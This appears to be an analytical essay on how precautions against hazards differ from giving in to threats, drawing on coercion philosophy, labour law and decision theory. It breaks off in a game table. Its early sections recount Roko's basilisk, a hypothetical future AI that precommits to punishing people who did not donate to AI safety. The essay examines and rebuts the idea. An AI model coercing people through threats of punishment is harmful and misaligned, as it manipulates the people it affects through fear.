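# Future Blackmail and Ordinary Risk Avoidance: How Threats of Future Punishment Differ from Reasons for Precaution

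## Two reasons to act against a future harm

People often give something up now to avoid a harm later. Sometimes they do this because the harm is likely enough and bad enough to be worth preventing, as when a family beside a river buys a flood barrier. At other times they do it because someone will inflict the harm if they don't. Philosophers of coercion, deterrence theorists and decision theorists (who study what it is rational to choose) all discuss this difference. It matters in practice because a good reason for giving something up in one case can be a poor one in the other.

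A donor might give $1,000 to a charity that works to reduce dangers from future artificial intelligence for either of two reasons. The donor may think that the danger is real and that the money will slightly reduce it. Or the donor may have heard that a future AI might punish people who could have given but did not, and may want to avoid the risk of punishment. The charity cannot tell from the donation which reason the donor had.

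With the first motive, the donor takes a precaution, which is a sacrifice made now to make a harm less likely or less severe. The harm is a hazard, meaning that nobody uses it to make a demand. With the second motive, the donor responds, or believes they are responding, to a threat, which is a plan to harm someone unless they comply, adopted in order to get them to comply. The two motives can lead to different choices when the facts change. If a second charity turns out to reduce the danger twice as well, a donor worried about the danger will switch to it, while a donor worried about punishment has to consider which gift the punisher would count.

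### Roko's post

The donor is a simplified version of the people a real blog post described. On 23 July 2010 the user Roko published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" on LessWrong, a community blog that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded. Roko was an intern at the blog's parent organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which hoped to ensure that the first superhuman AI would preserve human values. The fullest chronology is *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, whose editors are mostly critical of LessWrong. According to the article, Roko had written on 22 July about how altruists who thought the institute's work the most important thing in the world could give it as much as possible without feeling guilty about neglecting the people close to them. Some donors'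 partners had threatened to leave over the money.

The post of 23 July added a worse problem. Roko supposed that all went well and a benevolent AI came to run the world. Such an AI, he wrote, "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" (dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) but had given less than their whole disposable income to reducing them. Expecting punishment would lead donors to give more, which would bring the good outcome closer. People who had never heard of existential risk would not be punished. The likely victims were people who were already giving, "say, the least generous half" of them. Critics immediately questioned whether an AI that already existed would have any reason to carry out the punishment.

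Roko then concluded that his readers could "give even more to x-risk in an effort to avoid being punished". They had started giving because they thought humanity was in danger, and now they had a further reason to give, which was that the AI they were helping to bring about might punish them. Roko also offered them a cheap alternative. On the "many worlds" reading of quantum mechanics, anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch of reality, so a donor who bought one and firmly resolved to donate the winnings might count as having given in full. The ticket would do nothing about the danger from AI in nearly every branch, so buying it made sense only as a way to avoid punishment.

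Roko's post argued against building a certain kind of AI, though later retellings often turn it into an appeal for money or for help in building one. The institute planned at the time to give an AI the goal of "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for a hypothetical procedure that would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. Roko argued that an AI with this goal might torment the people who had worked for it, so nobody should build one. In the comments he asked for a design "that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". The two arguments are easy to confuse because they share the premise "If we build this machine, it will punish those who held back", which can lead a frightened person to help build the machine or lead people to build something else. RationalWiki's article contains both readings. Near the top it likens the basilisk to Pascal's wager,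 the argument that fear of an enormous loss should make us believe in God, and further down it notes that Roko was pointing to a flaw in the institute's plan.

### The ban and what followed

Yudkowsky replied in the comments, partly in capital letters, and called Roko an idiot. Within four hours he had deleted the post and its comments. He wrote in a notice that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko had reported that one person at the institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky also imposed a ban on the topic that lasted until October 2015. Roko left the site and deleted his other posts. Some months later he wrote that he wished he had never come across any of these ideas, and put the probability involved at about 1 in 500.

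Another user came up with the name in early 2011. A basilisk is a legendary serpent that kills with a glance, and the science fiction writer David Langford had borrowed the word in 1988 for an image that harms anyone who sees it.

The ban made the idea famous. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor wrote on RationalWiki that LessWrong was censoring a terrible idea and that its members "really do believe that". The passage grew into an article that was the main source on the affair for several years, because LessWrong's users could not discuss it on their own site. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and the magazine *Slate* ran a piece titled "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", which said that at least some LessWrong members accepted all of the argument's assumptions. The association has lasted, and Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?*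 (2026) introduces the basilisk as popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists".

Most LessWrong users did not believe the argument, and neither their discussion of it nor their moderator's ban shows otherwise. LessWrong's wiki says that commenters broadly rejected the argument when it appeared and that scepticism grew afterwards. The site has an obvious interest in saying so, but RationalWiki's editors, who do not, report that the deleted comments included extensive refutations of the post and that the threads moderators removed in later years were generally full of counterarguments. The ban therefore hid much of the evidence that people disagreed.

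*Roko's basilisk* reports that some commenters complained that reading the post had put them in more danger, and that distressed LessWrong readers later wrote to RationalWiki's editors for help. It also cites a 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider readership. Of the 1,606 people who answered a question about anxiety, 142 had at some time felt anxious about the basilisk, another 189 had too but said they worried about everything, and 1,275 had not. Respondents chose whether to take part, so these figures are weak evidence about the readership as a whole. Anxiety is also a poor guide to belief, since people can worry about an argument they think is wrong. The survey asked about belief separately. About 72% of those who answered said that Roko's argument was incorrect, 5% said that it was correct, and the rest accepted the argument but thought that its conclusions failed to apply for other reasons.

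Yudkowsky's own view is harder to establish from the record. In 2010 he told people not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to follow through on the threat. An outsider could reasonably conclude that he believed Roko's scenario, but the same comment advised ignoring all blackmail of this sort. He later explained on Reddit, in remarks that LessWrong's page reproduces, that he had never thought the scenario correct. He had feared that some unknown variant might work, and he was indignant that a person who believed he had found a dangerous thought had promptly published it. He has since called removing the post "a huge mistake".

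### Expected loss

The standard way to decide whether a precaution is worth its price is to compare the price with the expected loss it prevents, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. If a house has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would do $200,000 of damage, the expected loss is 0.01 × $200,000, or $2,000 a year. A barrier that costs $500 a year and reliably keeps the water out is worth buying because it saves the owner $1,500 a year on average.

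In 99 years out of 100, the owner pays $500 and gets nothing back, and the chance of at least one flood in thirty years is only about 26%. Buying the barrier is still not a mistake if no flood comes. The risk estimate can also be somewhat wrong without changing the decision, because 0.25% of $200,000 is $500, so the barrier is worth buying at any yearly flood risk above 0.25%. A leakier barrier that only halved the risk would remove $1,000 of expected loss, so it would still be worth buying at $500. At $2,500, even a perfect barrier would cost more than it saved on average, though an owner whom a flood would ruin might buy it anyway, for the same reason people buy insurance.

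A donor who regards AI as a hazard can reason in the same way, by asking how much $1,000 lowers the chance of a disaster and how bad the disaster would be. The method is sound in both cases, but the result is only as reliable as the estimates used, and the donor has nothing like a century of river records to base them on. RationalWiki's article reports that the Singularity Institute once used a calculation of this kind to claim that every dollar donated saved eight lives. At that rate, a $1,000 donation saves 8,000 people. If the estimate is too high by a factor of a million, the same donation saves less than a hundredth of one person.

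Yudkowsky's later account of the deletion has the same structure. He held that nobody could gain anything from reading Roko's post, so even a slight chance of harm justified removing it, however likely or unlikely the argument was to be true. That follows if deletion does no harm of its own. But the deletion exposed far more people to the idea than the post would have, and when a precaution spreads the harm it is meant to contain, that harm counts against it. The deletion was still a precaution, because Yudkowsky was trying to protect readers from a possible hazard and was not giving a future AI anything it wanted.

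The donor who fears punishment can use the same arithmetic as the owner of the house. They estimate the chance that a punishing AI will exist and will single them out, multiply by how bad the punishment would be, and compare the result with $1,000. But the owner could put the probability of a flood at 1% without asking how they would respond to the risk, because their willingness to pay for protection doesn't affect how often the river rises. Someone who uses punishment to extract money has a reason to target people who are likely to pay, as protection rackets do. If the punisher can tell who those people are, the donor's readiness to pay helps determine the probability of punishment, so the donor cannot estimate that probability without considering how they would respond to the threat.

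### Choices and policies

A single choice is a decision about what to do now, while a policy is a rule for how to respond to a kind of situation whenever it comes up. With a hazard such as a river, the distinction makes no practical difference, because the best policy is to make the best choice each time. It matters when other people can foresee the policy and act accordingly.

The economics paper *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a flood plain where, for society's sake, nobody should build. Once houses stand there, the government's best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People who want to live on the plain expect this, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. If people knew that the government would leave the plain unprotected whatever they did, they would stay away.

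Suppose that, compared with an empty plain, houses with levees leave the public $10 million worse off and houses without levees leave it $30 million worse off. A government that decides case by case will build levees once the houses are there. That is the right choice at that point, but the public still loses $10 million. If a government instead has a firm policy of never building levees, and people believe it, nobody builds the houses and the public loses nothing. If anyone did build, keeping to the policy would mean accepting the $30 million loss.

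In Kydland and Prescott's two-period mathematical model, a planner who decides case by case leaves out the product of two effects, that of the later decision on what people do beforehand and that of what people do beforehand on the general welfare. Choosing case by case gives the best result only if one of these effects is zero. The first is zero for a householder facing a river, since no later decision about levees changes how much rain has already fallen, but it is not zero for a government dealing with builders. Kydland and Prescott write that economic planning is "not a game against nature but, rather, a game against rational ...".

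Their argument requires only that people have some idea of how the government's decisions will respond to circumstances, not that they have perfect foresight. The planner in the model takes full account of the future effects of each decision, so the argument doesn't depend on anyone being short-sighted either. But choosing well today cannot change the expectations on which people acted yesterday. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society does best to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent.

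Fixed policies have their own drawbacks. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, retold the flood story with disaster relief in place of levees. Officials announce that anyone who builds on the plain will get no relief, but people build there anyway. After a flood and harrowing television pictures, the officials pay full compensation, and the cycle repeats. A binding rule against relief, perhaps in the constitution, would break the cycle, but it would also deny relief to people who had ignored no warning and could still lose their homes to a river that seldom floods. A milder rule might cap relief at 10% of a property's value, wherever the property stood. Buol and Vaughan also allow that officials with a reputation for keeping their word could make an exception after a once-in-a-thousand-years flood without setting off a building boom.

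This distinction separates the donor's two motives. A donor who sees AI as a hazard can judge each appeal for money separately, by asking what this $1,000 would achieve. A donor who fears a punisher also has to consider a policy on whether to pay when threatened, because others may learn of that policy and plan around it. This matters greatly in Roko's scenario, where the AI is supposed to influence donors entirely through what they expect of it. Some decision theories are built around policies. Updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed in discussions on LessWrong, evaluates whole policies, which are mappings from what an agent observes to what it does, and selects the action that the best policy prescribes.

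### Two senses of "blackmail"

The literature on these questions calls Roko's scenario blackmail. The word can mislead, because it usually means a threat to reveal damaging information unless the victim pays, and Roko's AI has no secret to reveal. Decision theorists use it for any extortion by threat, as this report does from here on. For example, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), a paper on how an ideally rational agent would choose, includes a problem called "retro blackmail", in which an AI researcher has the original source code of a wealthy intelligent system. The researcher uses the code to predict how the system would respond to a demand, and uses that prediction to decide whether to release a virus and make the demand. The threat comes from the virus rather than from damaging information.

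Even in that sense, the word assumes that somebody is making a demand, and nobody was making one in 2010. Roko's readers had received no message, and the supposed blackmailer did not exist. Three questions need answers before anyone can say what the donor should do. How does guarding against a hazard differ from giving in to a threat, if the same $1,000 can do either? What changes when someone sets up an enforcer, meaning a person, institution or machine whose job is to carry out the punishment? And can a threat give someone a reason to act if that person only imagined it?

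## Threats, warnings and offers

A person can spend the same $1,000 to guard against a hazard or to give in to a threat, so the difference must lie in where the harm comes from. Philosophers have mostly studied this difference as part of the theory of coercion, and most recent work starts from a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Earlier writers, from Thomas Aquinas to Immanuel Kant, thought of coercion mainly as the use of force, or the fear of it, by states and other powerful agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick left out direct force and asked how a threat changes the recipient's choices.

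### Nozick's conditions

Nozick looked for a set of conditions that hold whenever one person coerces another by a threat, and at no other time. He took a list from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and corrected it by thinking up cases that it got wrong. An ethics course's handout on Nozick, *Coercion* (2026), gives the corrected list. In plainer words, someone coerces a target into not doing something when all of the following are true:

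1. They threaten to bring about some consequence if the target does it, and they know that they are making this threat.
2. The threatened consequence makes doing it much less attractive to the target.
3. They chose the consequence partly because it would make doing it worse for the target.
4. The target does not do it.
5. The target holds back partly to avoid the consequence or to make it less likely.
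6. The target knows about the threat.
7. Doing it and suffering the consequence would leave the target worse off than holding back.

The list also covers threats that make people act, since a robber who makes a woman hand over her purse stops her from keeping it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's simplified version adds that the target must find the threat credible.

The handout illustrates the sixth condition with the words "One more step, and you are dead". The speaker means that he will shoot. The hearer notices a loose rock hanging over the path, takes the shout as a friendly warning about it and stands still. The speaker has made a threat and the hearer has stopped in order to stay alive, but the hearer was only being careful and has not been coerced. According to the handout, Nozick didn't need a separate condition for this, because a threat, like a warning or a promise, fails if the hearer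 doesn't understand what the speaker is doing. On either view, someone who doesn't know they are being threatened is not giving in to a threat.

If the speaker meant the rock, the same words are a warning. The hearer stops to avoid death in either case, but needs different information. The hearer might ask how loose the rock is and whether another path avoids it. With a gunman, the hearer needs to know whether he would really shoot, what he wants, and what he will ask for next from someone who has obeyed him.

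Other conditions exclude people who comply for an unrelated reason or who have nothing to fear. Maximilian Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity. The robber has not coerced this victim, because the fifth condition fails. The seventh condition excludes the case of a listener who says, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." A speaker who then falls silent has done what the listener wanted, but continuing would only have meant talking without being heard.

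The fourth condition is more controversial because it implies that a target who refuses has not been coerced. Most philosophers accept this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia objects that only the target's mood that day may separate successful coercion from a failed attempt. The dispute matters for questions about blame and consent, which arise only when the target has done something under pressure. It matters less for someone deciding how to respond, because a threat is already a threat before the target decides and remains one if they refuse.

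### Warnings

The third condition separates threats from warnings. Nozick tested it on an employer who tells workers before a union vote that the business will close if the union wins. The employer is making a threat if he would rather stay open but commits himself to closing in order to frighten the workers. He is also making a threat if he is indifferent between closing and staying open and chooses closure for its effect on the vote. He is giving a warning if he would rather close than deal with a union and says so only because the workers ought to know.

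The hard case is an employer who would rather close and says so in the hope of changing the vote. Nozick was inclined to call this a warning too, because the employer speaks to influence the workers but would close for other reasons. He compared it to a teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail. The teacher wants the student to work harder, but she would fail a lazy student anyway. According to the handout, critics may find the distinction unstable when the speaker is trying to change behaviour in both cases.

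The distinction matters in practice to the workers, though. If the employer would close after a union win whether or not he had said so, they will lose their jobs if the union wins. If he said it only to win the vote, he may have no wish to close once he has lost. The workers need to know which is true, but Nozick's condition gives them no way to find out. They cannot read the employer's mind, and if he is bluffing, he has every reason to present his threat as an honest warning.

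The speaker and the person who would do the harm can also be different people. A neighbour who tells a shopkeeper that the local gang burns down shops that don't pay is warning about somebody else's threat, and a preacher who describes divine punishment does not propose to inflict it. Likewise, if Roko's 2010 post described a threat at all, it was the AI's threat and Roko was passing it on, although a threat can work only once its target has heard of it.

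Warnings can be dishonest as well. A landowner might falsely warn walkers of a loose rock to keep them off a path. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a false warning arguably violates a person's autonomy but seems different from coercion. The walkers are avoiding a hazard that does not exist, so learning the truth would free them to use the path, while a person threatened by a determined gunman would only confirm that he means it by learning more about him.

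### A legal test

American labour law makes the same distinction between threats and warnings. Employers may tell workers what they think of unions as long as they make no "threat of reprisal or force or promise of benefit". In *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* (1969), which arose from disputes over union campaigns, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer may predict how a union would affect the company if the prediction rests on objective fact and concerns "demonstrably probable consequences beyond his control". An employer may also tell workers about a decision that management has already made to close the plant if they unionise.

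The union lost the vote at one of the employers in the case, which ran a wire-weaving operation. The company had never directly threatened to close the plant, but the Board found that its statements tended to make workers believe a union could lead to the plant's closing or the transfer of the weaving work, and cost the weavers their jobs. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the Board that the company had presented these outcomes as retaliation, not simply as predicted economic consequences. An employer can therefore make a threat without using the word "if", provided that workers would reasonably understand its statements as a threat.

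The Court's test relies on control and evidence, while Nozick's relies on the speaker's reasons. Judges have an obvious motive for preferring evidence, because nobody can produce an employer's real reason for wanting to close. An employer can, however, produce a letter from its largest customer saying that it will leave if prices go up.

The two tests can give different results, as with the employer who would rather stay open but commits himself to closing in order to frighten the workers. He has already made his decision by the time he speaks, so the Court's wording, read literally, might allow him to announce it. On Nozick's test he is making a threat, because he decided to close for the effect it would have on the workers. A similar problem arises when someone arranges for a punishment to follow automatically and then describes it as a fact about the world.

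Other legal scholars have looked instead at the workers' position. According to a review on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the legal scholar Oswalt asks whether workers had a credible fear of something relevant to the law's prohibitions, and how much control they had. Oswalt concludes that this approach would likely make all employer opposition to a union coercive, because workers fear the employer's authority and can lose their jobs at any time. He accepts that the law will not go so far. The approach recognizes that workers are vulnerable, but it cannot separate threats from warnings, since workers may be just as frightened and powerless when an employer truthfully tells them that the company is going bankrupt.

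### Offers and baselines

Threats also need to be distinguished from offers, which attach consequences to choices in the same way. A robber tells a passer-by that he will hurt her if she keeps her purse and leave her alone if she hands it over. A travel agent tells a customer that he will get a holiday if he pays and nothing if he doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, which is how things would otherwise stand. Being hurt is worse than what normally happens to people who keep their purses, so the robber is making a threat. Getting nothing is what normally happens to people who don't pay for a holiday, so the agent is making an offer. The wording alone doesn't determine whether a proposal is a threat, because "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber but could be an offer from a drug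 company.

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean what will probably happen or what morally ought to happen. The two usually coincide, but Nozick gave an example in which they don't. A slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason connected with the slave's behaviour. One day he says he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave can predict, because refusing would leave him no worse off than on any other day, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires, which is no beatings and no slavery. When the two differ, Nozick used the baseline that the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

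The example also shows how a hazard can become a threat without the harm getting worse. Until that morning, the slave could do nothing to affect the beatings and the owner was not using them to make a demand, so they were a hazard, like bad weather, even though a person inflicted them. Once the owner attaches a demand, the slave can avoid the next day's beating by complying, and the owner learns what he can get by offering to withhold one.

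The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why Nozick lets the recipient's preferences decide whether a proposal is a threat or an offer only when the two baselines diverge. Letting them decide every time, however, would have strange results. Most people would prefer free electricity, so a company that cut off customers for not paying would be threatening them.

Other philosophers use the moral baseline throughout. The best known, Alan Wertheimer, held that a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often means violating their rights. Michael Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, illustrates the appeal of this view with two pharmacists. One runs a private business and charges $50 for a medicine that the customer urgently needs. The other is publicly funded and must dispense the medicine free, but demands a $50 bribe. Both withhold the medicine unless the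 customer pays $50, but only the second customer seems to have a claim to the money back, because they already had a right to the medicine.

The moral baseline works less well for threats that people have a right to make. Kiener notes that many people would say a police officer coerces a gunman by shouting "Drop the gun or I will shoot", although the officer may be acting properly. If coercion requires a wrongful proposal, an officer who acts properly is not coercing anyone. Garnett responds that the word "coercion" covers two ideas, a kind of wrong and a way in which a person's life goes badly when others impose their will on it. The officer's demand can be justified, but it is still a threat rather than a hazard, because the officer plans to harm the gunman unless he complies and has adopted that plan to make him comply.

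### The merchant who raises prices

Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, objected to using the expected course of events as the baseline. When a merchant raises his prices, his customers are worse off than they had reason to expect, but he is only making them a worse offer. According to the same course's handout on Frankfurt, also called *Coercion* (2026), he proposed a "subtraction baseline", which compares the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. Without the merchant, the customers would have no goods to buy, so even the higher price leaves them no worse off than this baseline.

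Frankfurt made an exception for a proposer who has the recipient in his power. This happens when the recipient cannot readily get what they need from anyone else, going without it would make their life significantly worse, and the proposer demands something unfair or improper in return. A grocer who doubles the price of strawberries is therefore making an offer, but the only supplier of a life-saving drug may be making a threat if he demands that a patient beat someone up to get it. Frankfurt also imagined a victim with magic boots that could carry him away instantly, so a robber would have no power over him.

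The exception handles the examples well, but applying it requires a moral judgment about whether a price is fair. Imagining the proposer absent therefore gives a factual answer only when nobody depends on him. Another handout from the course, *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), lists Frankfurt as a defender of the moral baseline.

It is also unclear how much to subtract. If we subtract only the slave owner's latest proposal, the daily beatings continue, so the proposal is an offer. But if we also subtract the owner and the institution of slavery, there are no beatings, so it is a threat.

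### How much pressure

Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, tried in 1986 to do without baselines by measuring how hard a proposal presses on the person who receives it. A coercer gives the target a choice between two costs, that of meeting the demand and that of suffering the threatened harm. Feinberg called the difference between them the differential coercive pressure:

differential pressure = cost of the threatened harm − cost of the demand

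He rated demands by how bad complying would be for the target, from 1 for pouring a cup of coffee to 10 for betraying one's comrades. If someone demands the coffee and threatens a harm that the target rates at 8, the pressure is 7. If the same harm backs a demand for betrayal, the pressure is −2, and the target would rather suffer the harm. These ratings reflect the target's own standards. Someone terrified of being patted on the back might sign away their property to avoid it, and the pressure on them would be enormous, though a court might refuse to treat a pat on the back as a serious harm.

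The formula gives the same result for hazards. The flood barrier in the earlier example saved the owner of the riverside house an average of $1,500 a year after its cost. Suppose the house is on a hill instead, and a gang demands $500 a year. If refusing carries a 1% yearly chance of $200,000 in damage, and paying removes that risk, the pressure is again $1,500, so the owner would gain as much from paying the gang as from paying the builder. The calculation leaves out that the gang chose the damage in order to collect the $500, and that it might demand $1,000 next year if the owner pays promptly.

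Besides the formula, Feinberg's definition of coercion required a demand, a threat with some evidence behind it, and a coercer who actively interferes with the target's options so that the target cannot both refuse and escape the harm. These requirements exclude the river because they describe what the coercer does. The formula adds only a measure of how strongly the target feels the pressure.

Frankfurt thought the source of the pressure should not matter for freedom or responsibility. He described a man at a fork in the road who learns that taking the left-hand path will start an avalanche. In one version a person on the hillside will set it off, and in the other natural conditions will. The man takes the right-hand path both times, moved by the same irresistible desire to live, and Frankfurt saw no reason to call him less free in one case than in the other. Frankfurt also held that coercion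 requires a motive the victim cannot control, so someone who calmly hands over a wallet because it is the sensible thing to do has not been coerced.

Frankfurt may be right about the man's freedom on that one occasion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that coercers respond to the incentives of the people they threaten, whereas the weather does not. If a society readily excuses people who give in, giving in becomes more reasonable, and so does trying to coerce them. If would-be coercers know that a target will not yield, they have less to gain from a threat. The danger to someone known to refuse can therefore differ between the two cases. A natural avalanche is just as likely whichever path the man is known to prefer, while the person on the hillside may stay at home if he expects to be ignored.

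### The power to enforce

The philosopher Scott Anderson argues that accounts like these pay too little attention to the coercer. Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008) separates Nozick's conditions about the coercer from those about the target. The first group requires the coercer to make a threat, intend it to work and believe that it will. A man with a real gun can meet these conditions, but so can a child with an obviously toy water pistol, and so may a bookseller who "threatens" to keep a book unless the buyer pays more.

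Nozick can exclude the child because nobody who recognises a water pistol will obey someone holding it. Anderson objects that this relies on the target's reaction without explaining it. People fear gunmen because of what guns do and what gunmen have done before. To coerce people with a weapon, someone generally has to get one, carry it, let the victim know about it and be ready for obvious countermeasures. Even a bluffer with an imitation gun depends on the reputation of people who had real ones. The threat also weakens if the gunman is likely to face massive retaliation.

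Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, develops this into a rival theory. He contrasts it with what he calls the "pressure" approach, which he traces to Nozick and which explains coercion by a threat's effect on the target's will. The "enforcement" approach explains coercion by a large difference in power, which the coercer creates or exploits to limit what the other person can do. Prison is a standard example of coercion on this view, although a locked door may leave the prisoner no decision to make. On the pressure approach, locking someone up is not coercion.

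Anderson's objection suggests better questions for a target to ask. A shopkeeper who receives a demand from an unknown gang should ask whether the gang exists, whether it has burned down other shops and whether the police would catch it. Imagining how bad a fire would be helps little in answering these questions. Similarly, Roko's description of the punishment could make the donor very anxious, but that anxiety is not evidence that any AI will have both the power to punish past donors and a reason to use it.

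Power alone does not make something a threat, however. An armed police officer can warn a walker about a loose rock, and a flood can do more damage than a gang. Anderson's account therefore needs to include what the powerful person is trying to achieve, and it does, because he treats coercion as something an agent does intentionally.

### A rescuer who wants $1,000

These accounts lead to different conclusions when someone demands payment to prevent a harm he did not cause. Suppose a child is drowning beside a pier and her father cannot swim. A stranger who swims well says he will save her for $1,000. The case adapts one of Nozick's, in which the person in the water must promise the money.

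A stranger who will rescue a drowning child only for a fee is making a threat if strangers normally rescue children for free, but an offer if they normally walk past. In the first case, he proposes to leave the child worse off than anyone would expect unless he is paid. Under a moral baseline, his proposal is a threat if he has a duty to help. But a baseline that includes only people's rights may give the opposite result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* observe that refusing an easy rescue might violate nobody's rights, in which case the stranger could charge an exorbitant sum without threatening or coercing anyone.

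Under Frankfurt's method, we first imagine the situation without the stranger. The child would drown, so the stranger's proposal looks like an offer. But the father desperately needs help and has nobody else to turn to, so whether the proposal is a threat or an offer depends on whether the price is fair. Charging $1,000 seems unfair for two minutes in calm water, but it might be reasonable if the stranger would be risking his life in a storm.

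| Baseline | Merchant who raises prices | Slave owner's proposal | Rescuer who wants $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What usually happens | Threat | Offer | Depends on whether strangers usually help |
| What morality requires | Offer, unless customers have a claim to the old price | Threat | Threat, if the stranger has a duty to help |
| What would happen without the proposer | Offer | Depends on whether slavery is subtracted too | Offer, unless the price is unfair |

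Feinberg's measure doesn't help here, because the pressure on the father is the value he places on his daughter's life minus $1,000, and it would be the same if $1,000 were the cost of hiring a boat. *Coercion, compulsion, force* reports that Feinberg tried several baselines on the drowning case and similar cases, and concluded that any that gave the right verdict did so by accident.

The father should pay regardless of which label is correct. The water is a hazard, because it will drown his daughter whether or not he is known as a man who pays. But the stranger can set the price according to what he thinks the father will give. Someone who announced in advance that they would never pay more than $100 for a rescue might get a greedy stranger to charge less, but they would also risk getting no rescue. A single proposal can therefore combine a danger that doesn't depend on the target's policy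 with a price that does.

The case is much easier if the stranger pushed the child in. Without him she would be safe on the pier, so his demand is plainly a threat, even though by the time he speaks she will drown unless he acts. The philosopher David Zimmerman made a similar point using the example of an employer who offers starvation wages to a destitute person on an island. If the employer prevented anyone from building a boat to leave, we should compare the job with the life the worker could have had on the mainland. The baseline has to exclude the effects of anything the proposer did to create the need.

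### A harm the speaker could prevent

The last difficulty arises when the speaker did not cause a danger but could stop it. Suppose a sluice keeper upstream tells the owner of a riverside house that it will probably flood that night. The keeper could divert the water by opening a gate. If he makes no demand and has some other reason for keeping the gate shut, such as protecting a hospital on the other bank, he is giving a warning, and the owner should move the furniture upstairs.

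If the keeper says he will open the gate only for $500, he can no longer claim to be reporting a fact about the river. Feinberg's definition covers him because it includes threats to "cause or fail to prevent" something unwelcome. His defence would also fail the Supreme Court's test, because he can prevent the consequence and it is therefore not beyond his control. On Frankfurt's view, the answer again depends on whether $500 is a fair price, and it surely isn't if opening the gate is already the keeper's job.

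In a less obvious version, the keeper makes no demand. He says truthfully that the house will flood and mentions that his brother sells flood barriers for $500. Whether this is a warning depends on why the gate is shut. If it would be shut anyway, the owner is buying protection from a hazard. If the keeper is leaving it shut to sell barriers, he has chosen the flood partly for its effect on the owner's decision, and his apparent advice is part of a protection racket. The owner does not know this, so by Nozick's sixth condition the keeper has not coerced him into buying, but he has deceived the owner about the kind of danger he faces. The owner thinks he is taking a precaution, but his $500 rewards the keeper for leaving the gate shut and gives the keeper a reason to do it again.

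Nozick's third condition is therefore the main way to separate threats from hazards and warnings, and it needs no baseline. The condition is met if someone chose the harm, or chose to let it happen, partly because it would give the target a reason to comply. Anderson's questions about power help to show whether such a person could carry out the threat. A baseline is needed when the harm consists of withholding something, because we then have to know whether the target could expect it or had a right to it.

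Roko's AI would be making a threat on most accounts of how threats differ from offers. Its supposed victims would ordinarily expect no punishment, would on most moral views deserve none for keeping part of their income, and would suffer none if the AI did not exist. The classification is less clear for a milder AI that shared its benefits only with people who had donated. People who think everyone has a right to a share would call this a threat, while those who think the AI owes nobody anything would call it an offer.

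## Whether the danger depends on how you respond

Nozick's third condition depends on why someone chose a harm, which the target of a demand often can't find out. Writers on decision theory have proposed testing instead whether the target would be in less danger if others knew that the target would ignore the demand.

Suppose a neighbour plays loud music every night and offers to turn it down for $10. He may simply like loud music, or he may play it only to collect the $10. Either way, you can pay him or put up with the noise, so your options don't reveal his motive. To work that out, you have to ask whether he would play the music beside someone he knew would never pay. He would play it just as often if he likes loud music, but he would have no reason to if he only wants the money.

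### Telling blackmail from trade

Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to LessWrong, raised the problem in December 2010 in a post called *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*. The site's ban on Roko's argument was in force, and Nesov asked commenters to leave powerful AIs out of the discussion. He wanted to know what "blackmail" means in the rule of thumb "don't respond to blackmail". His first answer compared the target's options with a default, meaning how things would stand if the other party did nothing. A blackmailer leaves the target with two options that are both worse than the default, one of which suits the blackmailer better. In ordinary bargaining, the deals on offer are better for the target than the default.

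This did not satisfy Nesov, because the default is no longer available by the time the target has to choose. The owner of a car can pay the man who threatens to blow it up or risk losing it, but cannot undo the threat. Yet if we ignore the default, refraining from harm seems like a favour, as in Nesov's example of a "charitable gift of not blowing up your car". He suspected that "blackmail" might only be a name for the feeling that one shouldn't cooperate. If so, the advice not to respond to blackmail depends mostly on intuitions that nobody has spelled out.

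The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong also came to think that the default carries most of the weight. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, he recalls having argued that little else separates extortion from an offer to trade. His argument takes the form of a short game. A racketeer can leave a house owner alone, which is the default, or make a threat. If he makes one, the owner pays or refuses, and after a refusal the racketeer attacks or backs down. With some illustrative figures, the outcomes are as follows:

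| Outcome | Owner | Racketeer |
|---|---|---|
| No threat (the default) | $0 | $0 |
| Threat, owner pays | −$500 | +$500 |
| Threat, owner refuses, racketeer backs down | $0 | $0 |
| Threat, owner refuses, racketeer attacks | −$200,000 | −$5,000 |

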